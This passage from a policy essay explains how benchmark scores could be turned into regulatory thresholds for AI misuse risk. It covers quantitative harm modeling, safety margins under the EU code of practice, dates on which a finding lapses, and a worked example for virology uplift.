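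Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected harm from a misuse risk by multiplying the number of attempts a year, the chance that each succeeds, and the damage each success does. In an invented example, criminals make 200 attempts a year at a kind of attack, 1 percent succeed without AI, and each success does $5 million of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If the regulator will accept another $10 million a year, it can allow the success rate to double. Researchers then have to find the benchmark score at which models would raise the success rate to 2 percent.

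The acceptable success rate depends on who can use the model. If the developer's identity checks cut the extra harm to a tenth, the success rate of people with access could rise to 11 percent before the total exceeded the limit. The score that triggers action could then be higher for a model with restricted access than for one anyone can download, which a single score limit doesn't allow.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out six steps meant to turn evidence such as benchmark scores into estimates of harm that a regulator can compare with a risk threshold. A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), divides attacks into stages and chooses a benchmark for each. It treats the hardest task a model can solve as a sign of how much the model would help an attacker at that stage.

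The results are still too uncertain to set a legal limit. Anterola and colleagues estimated that to keep the added damage below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to restrict a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview to about 1.5 percent of the exposure that comes with public access. That figure assumes that cybercrime does $500 billion of damage a year, an estimate with a 90 percent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If the added damage is proportional to that total, the figure could be anywhere from 0.75 to 7.5 percent, before accounting for uncertainty in the other inputs. The researchers describe their inputs as illustrative, and they found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons.

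Better science wouldn't settle how much risk to accept, either. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of official limits on the yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people. A British limit for transporting dangerous substances is one in a million, while a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is one in 100 billion.

Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk estimates to inform capability thresholds without determining them. They also expect companies to underestimate risk if a high estimate would stop a release. One remedy is to have a different assessor estimate each step, such as acquiring a biological weapon and releasing it, so that nobody can easily adjust the total. Even a rough calculation is useful because critics can dispute each number, which they can't do when a company simply announces a threshold.

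### What the EU code requires

The EU code of practice is voluntary, and companies may comply with the AI Act in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A company that signs must define measurable tiers for each major risk. The tiers must refer to what models can do and include at least one that the company's model has not reached. The company may proceed with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable after adding a safety margin.

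Unlike a statistical guard band, the margin must also allow for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out what the model can do, and safeguards that people get around. The company must explain its margins to the AI Office. The code requires only that the margin be "appropriate for the systemic risk", and doesn't specify how large it should be or how to weigh a miss against a false alarm.

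One part of the code uses benchmark scores more directly. A company can skip outside evaluation of a risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on every relevant benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error or a minor increase that adds no material risk. The company must also include a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty. The allowance for error makes the test easier to pass, while the safety margin makes it harder. An equally capable model would, by chance, score higher on at least one of four independent benchmarks about 94 percent of the time, so a strict comparison would almost always reject it. A generous allowance for error would let in models that are slightly more capable. The code requires the reference model to have gone through the full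 assessment itself, unless it was on the market before the code, so a company can't avoid the assessment through a long series of small increases.

Companies have adopted the idea of a margin without publishing its size. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels of ability, to give warning if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Google may adjust an alert threshold if progress is so fast that the "safety buffer" is no longer adequate. It may also adjust the threshold after a model reaches it, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level. This is a sensible way to correct a bad threshold, but it also allows a company to change a threshold that its own model has just reached.

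A company could calculate how far below a dangerous capability tier to set its alert threshold. METR's example framework places a model in its cyberattack tier if it can solve, half the time, hacking problems that take a human expert eight hours. Vanschoren cites METR's 2025 estimate that the length of task AI agents could complete was doubling about every seven months. If hacking followed that trend and the company tested once a year, it would need an alert threshold of about 2.4 hours. If it tested every three months, the threshold could be about six hours.

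But California's SB 53 gives companies a reason to stay vague about margins, as it does about other numerical limits. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, is both the company's framework under California law and the public summary of its framework under the EU code.

### When a finding should lapse

A margin also gets used up as models improve. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* used Cybench in December 2025 under criteria that called for benchmarks models had not yet mastered. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had rejected Cybench because leading models were scoring about 93 percent.

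Putting an expiry date on a finding limits how long a mistake can last. The EU code requires companies to reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months, and to list foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for releasing a model would no longer hold. Vanschoren suggests updating safety benchmarks every six months. The law also has to settle what happens after one finding expires and before the next is made. If misses are the worse mistake, temporary safeguards should apply when a finding that a model is safe expires, and existing safeguards should stay until someone shows they are unnecessary.

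The regulator can then use new uplift trials to correct the threshold. It can raise the threshold if models that score 60 percent turn out to give novices no useful help, and should lower it if models that score 45 percent help a lot. This corrects proxy errors in both directions, which a guard band can't do. But each trial tests only a few models, and its result is uncertain too, so the regulator shouldn't change the threshold sharply after one surprising result.

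### One model through a combined scheme

The remedies work best together, as in this example with illustrative numbers. Suppose a regulator wants to stop AI models from helping novices make biological weapons. Working back from a risk threshold, it decides that the danger begins at a true level of 60 percent on a 300-question virology test. It requires testers to use a version of the model that doesn't refuse. It treats missing a dangerous model as fifty times as bad as imposing needless safeguards, which would limit advanced virology help to approved laboratories.

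The standard error at 60 percent is 2.8 points, so the guard band is about 6 points. Users have typically got another 4 points out of a model within six months of its release. The regulator subtracts both from 60 percent and acts at 50 percent. A model that scores below 50 percent still gets a closer look if it fails a separate test of practical troubleshooting.

A company's new model scores 55 percent, which would have been under a limit of 60 with no margin. Past results suggest that 17 percent of models over the score line are dangerous, so the regulator presumes that this one is and requires the safeguards. Outside experts then examine the model for 20 working days, the period given in the EU code as appropriate for most evaluations. Their examination catches 90 percent of dangerous models and clears 90 percent of harmless ones. They find no danger, which lowers the chance that the model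 is dangerous to 2.3 percent. The safeguards stay because this is still just above the 2 percent line.

The company now pays for an uplift trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting dangerous uplift and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. The trial detects no dangerous uplift, and the regulator lifts the safeguards.

| Stage | Result | Chance that the model is dangerous | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
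| Before testing | None yet | 10% | Model not released |
| Virology test | 55%, over the line of 50% | 17% | On |
| Expert examination | No dangerous help found | 2.3% | On |
| Uplift trial | No uplift found | 0.5% | Off |
| New software, four months later | Score rises to 66% | Unknown until retested | On |

The calculation assumes that the experts' errors are independent of errors in the trial. If both used the same poor software, the chance of danger would be higher than 0.5 percent. In the last row, free software published four months after the regulator lifts the safeguards raises the model's score by 11 points. The regulator had allowed for a rise of only 4, so its finding lapses and the safeguards return while the experts test the model again.

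The safeguards can be restored only if the company still controls the model. If it had let people download the weights, a mistake would have been permanent, and the regulator should treat that mistake as much worse. If the regulator counted it as 500 times as bad as requiring needless safeguards, it would act whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeded 0.2 percent. If that chance were 0.5 percent, the company could sell access to the model through its own service but could not offer it for download.
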